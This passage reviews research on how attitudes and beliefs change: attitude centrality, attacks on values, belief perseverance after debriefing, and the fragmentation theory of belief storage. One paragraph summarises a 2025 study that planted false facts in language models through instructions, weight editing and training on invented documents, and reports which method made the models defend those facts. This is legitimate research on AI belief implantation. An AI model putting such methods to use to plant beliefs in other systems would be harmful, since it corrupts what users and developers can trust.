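An attitude is central if it has many strong connections to others in the network. *A cognitive structural approach to message design* (2026) recommends finding a person's central concepts and aiming messages at them, because changing these should have the largest effect on her judgements and behaviour. Many theories also predict that central attitudes are the hardest to change, because the attitudes connected to them hold them in place.

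In *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, Brandt and Vallabha (2023) tested whether central attitudes are harder to change than peripheral ones. They ran three experiments, one with 890 American conservatives and two with about 1,300 liberals each. They used moral reframing, arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. For example, an advocate of environmental laws might tell conservatives that polluting the countryside is unpatriotic. Nine of the 12 attempts changed people's attitudes, and central attitudes were no harder to change.

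A later preprint, *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change*, found that people's central attitudes were more stable over time than their peripheral ones in surveys that followed 2,731 people. In experiments with 2,195 people, messages against central attitudes provoked more negative thoughts and feelings, and people rated the arguments as worse. Yet the messages changed central attitudes about as much as peripheral ones.

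One possible explanation is that central attitudes change when somebody argues against them, but drift back afterwards because the beliefs around them have stayed the same. Measurements taken straight after a message would miss the drift. Another is that people's friends and newspapers keep reinforcing the attitudes that matter most to their politics. Either way, stability over time is a poor guide to how someone will respond to an argument. Centrality also doesn't measure how much other beliefs depend on an attitude, because the connections in these networks have no direction. An attitude could be central because many others support it, even if it supports none of them.

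### Attacking a value or a reason

Most of these experiments changed one opinion and looked for effects on related opinions. Others changed a belief that plausibly supports an opinion and checked whether the opinion changed too.

HuffPost's *Creating Attitude Change by Influencing Values* describes a 2012 experiment in which Kevin Blankenship, Duane Wegener and Renee Murray tested whether attacking a value changes people's opinion of a related policy. They gave students an essay arguing that fair pay laws reduce productivity and can bankrupt companies. They told some students that the professor who wrote it wanted to attack the laws, and others that he wanted to attack equality. The text was otherwise the same. Students who thought he was attacking equality became much less favourable to the laws, while the others hardly changed their opinion.

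In two further studies, an essay attacking equality also lowered students' support for affirmative action and civil rights policies. It did not affect their opinions about nuclear power, which the researchers connected with the value of protecting the environment, or about letting the CIA read private emails, which they connected with freedom. The opinions that changed were therefore the ones that a map of these beliefs would show as depending on equality. If the essay had just made students more negative about everything, their support for nuclear power should have fallen too.

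The researchers' explanation is that people have practice defending policies but seldom have to defend values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of such experiments, describes the idea that values are truisms, which people absorb from those around them and keep without many reasons. Making someone explain why she values equality can therefore weaken her commitment to it. A mild attack beforehand may protect the value by prompting her to think of reasons. On this view, a value that supports many opinions can still be easy to shake, at least briefly, which would make it a clear case of a load-bearing belief with little entrenchment.

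Changing one value can also change others. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested a theory that arranges values in a circle, with compatible values near each other and conflicting ones opposite. Making one set of values more important to people also made compatible values more important and conflicting ones less important. This is dynamic constraint among fairly deep commitments, but it doesn't show that people inferred one value from another. Someone who comes to value security more may simply become less enthusiastic about adventure.

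The experiments in *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) are closest to the methods for tracing a person's reasons. The researchers used a language model to ask people about an issue they cared about and identify the belief they described as central to their attitude. The model then wrote a factual argument against either that belief or another relevant belief they had not mentioned. A control group read something unrelated. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the effect lasted at least a week. But rebutting the central belief changed people's attitudes more, and for longer, than rebutting the other belief.

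Rebutting the reasons people gave had more effect than rebutting other relevant claims, so people don't invent all the reasons they give. The result may also explain why fact-checking often corrects people's beliefs without changing their attitudes. For example, a fact-checker who refutes Paul's study on congestion charges corrects a belief his opposition never depended on.

The comparison does not show how much a person's attitude depends on her stated reason. An argument against that reason may also contain points that count directly against the attitude, and people may be more impressed by an argument that answers what they have just said. To estimate the swing, we would also need to divide the change in the attitude by the change in the belief. If confidence in the stated reason fell by 0.2 and confidence in the conclusion fell by 0.05, the swing would be 0.25, which is too small to make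 the reason a crux for most people.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People do not always give up a belief when they lose the evidence for it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, had students try to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some students that they had done well and others that they had done badly, and later explained that the scores had been chosen at random before the test. The students understood this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they had done badly. In the second experiment, observers who watched both the test and the explanation also kept their first impressions.

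Gilbert Harman relied on findings like these when he argued that people don't need to keep track of their reasons. But a student who believes she has done well may start to explain why, perhaps by remembering how easily she can tell when a friend is upset. When she learns that the score was meaningless, she still has that memory, so the belief she first based on the score now has independent support, even if that support is poor. Ross and colleagues found that the impressions generally disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such beliefs survive, perhaps because the explanation led students to distrust the reasons they had added.

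People also use information after accepting that it was false. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, describe a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, whose participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next said that there were not. Over 90 per cent of participants remembered the correction, yet 90 per cent still referred to the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire. One participant, for example, answered "Burning paint" when asked what might have caused the toxic fumes.

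Corrections often work better than this. In *Unringing the bell*, 52 per cent of participants came to believe in an event that never happened. After the researchers explained the deception, under 7 per cent still believed in it, as did 8 per cent of those who answered three days later. *Debriefing works* reports that belief in invented news stories had fallen a week after a detailed explanation. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher’s Credibility?*, participants gave up their bad opinion of a scientist after learning he had been cleared. But *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* found that standard explanations were especially likely to fail for partisan claims. A fuller correction, which participants had to acknowledge, returned their beliefs to where they had started.

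It probably matters whether the false belief explained something else. Someone who stops believing in an invented childhood event has nothing left to explain, but participants who were told there was no paint or gas in the warehouse were left without a cause for the fire.

### Beliefs in separate fragments

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think beliefs often fail to change together because people don't store them together. They contrast two theories of how the mind stores beliefs.

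| | The Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One store for all beliefs | Many separate stores, or fragments |
| Revision | Takes all of a person's beliefs into account | Usually affects one fragment at a time |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Other beliefs adjust until they fit | Can persist in different fragments |
| Copies of a belief | None | The same belief can be in several fragments |
| Hardest beliefs to revise | Those whose loss would require the most changes | Those with the most copies |

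According to the fragmentation theory, participants in the warehouse experiment stored the claim about paint and gas in one fragment, along with what they knew about the fire's causes, and stored the correction in another. They then drew on the first fragment when asked about the fumes and on the second when asked about corrections.

The theory also explains why people can improve a guess by guessing twice and averaging. When researchers asked what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. This makes sense if people consult different fragments of what they know each time, because the two guesses would then contain partly independent errors that tend to cancel out. If people consulted everything they knew each time, a second guess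 should only add error.

This complicates the deletion test, which assumes that a person who gives up a belief gives it up everywhere. Suppose Ruth reads a convincing article and decides that animal research is unreliable. If a second copy of her old belief that the research is reliable remains, she may keep citing studies when she argues with farmers. Her map would correctly show which beliefs depend on the research but would not predict what she says.

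Bendaña and Mandelbaum also argue that the hardest beliefs to revise are flattering ones about oneself, such as "I am a good person". They say people would believe mathematicians who told them that 2 + 2 is not always 4 in some algebra, but not ethicists who told them they were bad people. The comparison is unfair, because someone can accept that such an algebra exists without doubting ordinary arithmetic. Their evidence from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing an inconsistency, is more convincing. Recruits who go through a painful initiation tend to like the group more afterwards, as if they had reasoned that they would be stupid to suffer that much for a group they disliked. People with low self-esteem don't show this effect, which suggests that it depends on people's opinion of themselves.

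The main weakness of the theory is that it can fit almost any result, because researchers can conclude afterwards that two beliefs were in the same fragment if a change spread and in different fragments if it didn't. Coppock and Green's readers may have stored their beliefs about trains and hospitals separately, or they may have seen no reason to connect them. The theory would be easier to test if researchers could predict which beliefs share a fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people store beliefs according to where they learned them, so an experimenter could teach two related facts in the same room or in different rooms, then correct one and check whether belief in the other changes.

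Researchers can plant a single false belief in a language model and measure its effects more thoroughly than they could in a person. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, in three ways. They stated the claim in the model's instructions, edited the parts of the model that store such facts, or trained it further on tens of thousands of invented documents. They then tested the model on related tasks, such as writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Instructions and documents both produced widespread effects, while direct editing mostly did not. But models given only instructions often abandoned the claim when challenged, whereas those trained on documents usually defended it, unless it contradicted something as basic as the law of gravity. A model trained on a false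 law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The documents also described some of each claim's consequences, so the model did not have to infer all of them. How much a new belief affects other beliefs may therefore depend on how it was acquired as well as on what it implies.

### From policies to deeper commitments

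Most of the experiments on people concern American politics and last less than an hour, so they are a limited guide to what would happen if someone stopped being a utilitarian or a moral realist. The closest are the studies that challenged people's values, where the change did spread to their views on particular policies. But making students less sure of equality for an afternoon is very different from persuading one of them to stop valuing it.

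The size of the change to the belief also matters. If Leah became slightly less confident in utilitarianism, her verdicts might change too little for an ordinary survey to detect, even if giving it up would reverse several of them.

The effects could grow or shrink over time. Coppock and Green waited a month, but Leah might take years to work through what her new theory implies about promises, charity and having children, often because a decision forces her to think about it. But a changed value may not last. *The New State That We Are Building* mentions research on migrants whose values had changed after they moved and had returned to their earlier levels two years later. Time alone may also not be enough, since the Tibetan monks and nuns feared death despite years of studying the doctrine of no-self.

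These experiments also have a selection problem. Coppock and Green acknowledge that the people whose minds they changed may have had the least constrained opinions, which are presumably easier to change. The problem is likely to be worse for deeper commitments. Someone whose whole life depends on her religion will probably not abandon it during an experiment, while someone who abandons it after reading one article probably had little in her life that depended on it.

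A better test would start with the person's own reasons. Coppock and Green, like Keskintürk, chose for themselves which opinions ought to be connected, so when changing one opinion didn't change the others, it was unclear whether participants had failed to follow a connection or had never accepted it. Researchers could ask each participant which of her other beliefs she bases on a given belief, record her answers, and only then argue against that belief. They could track the beliefs she named, along with some she said were unrelated, for a year or more. If only the beliefs she named changed, her account would be accurate. If the others changed as well, more of her beliefs would depend on the challenged belief than she realised.
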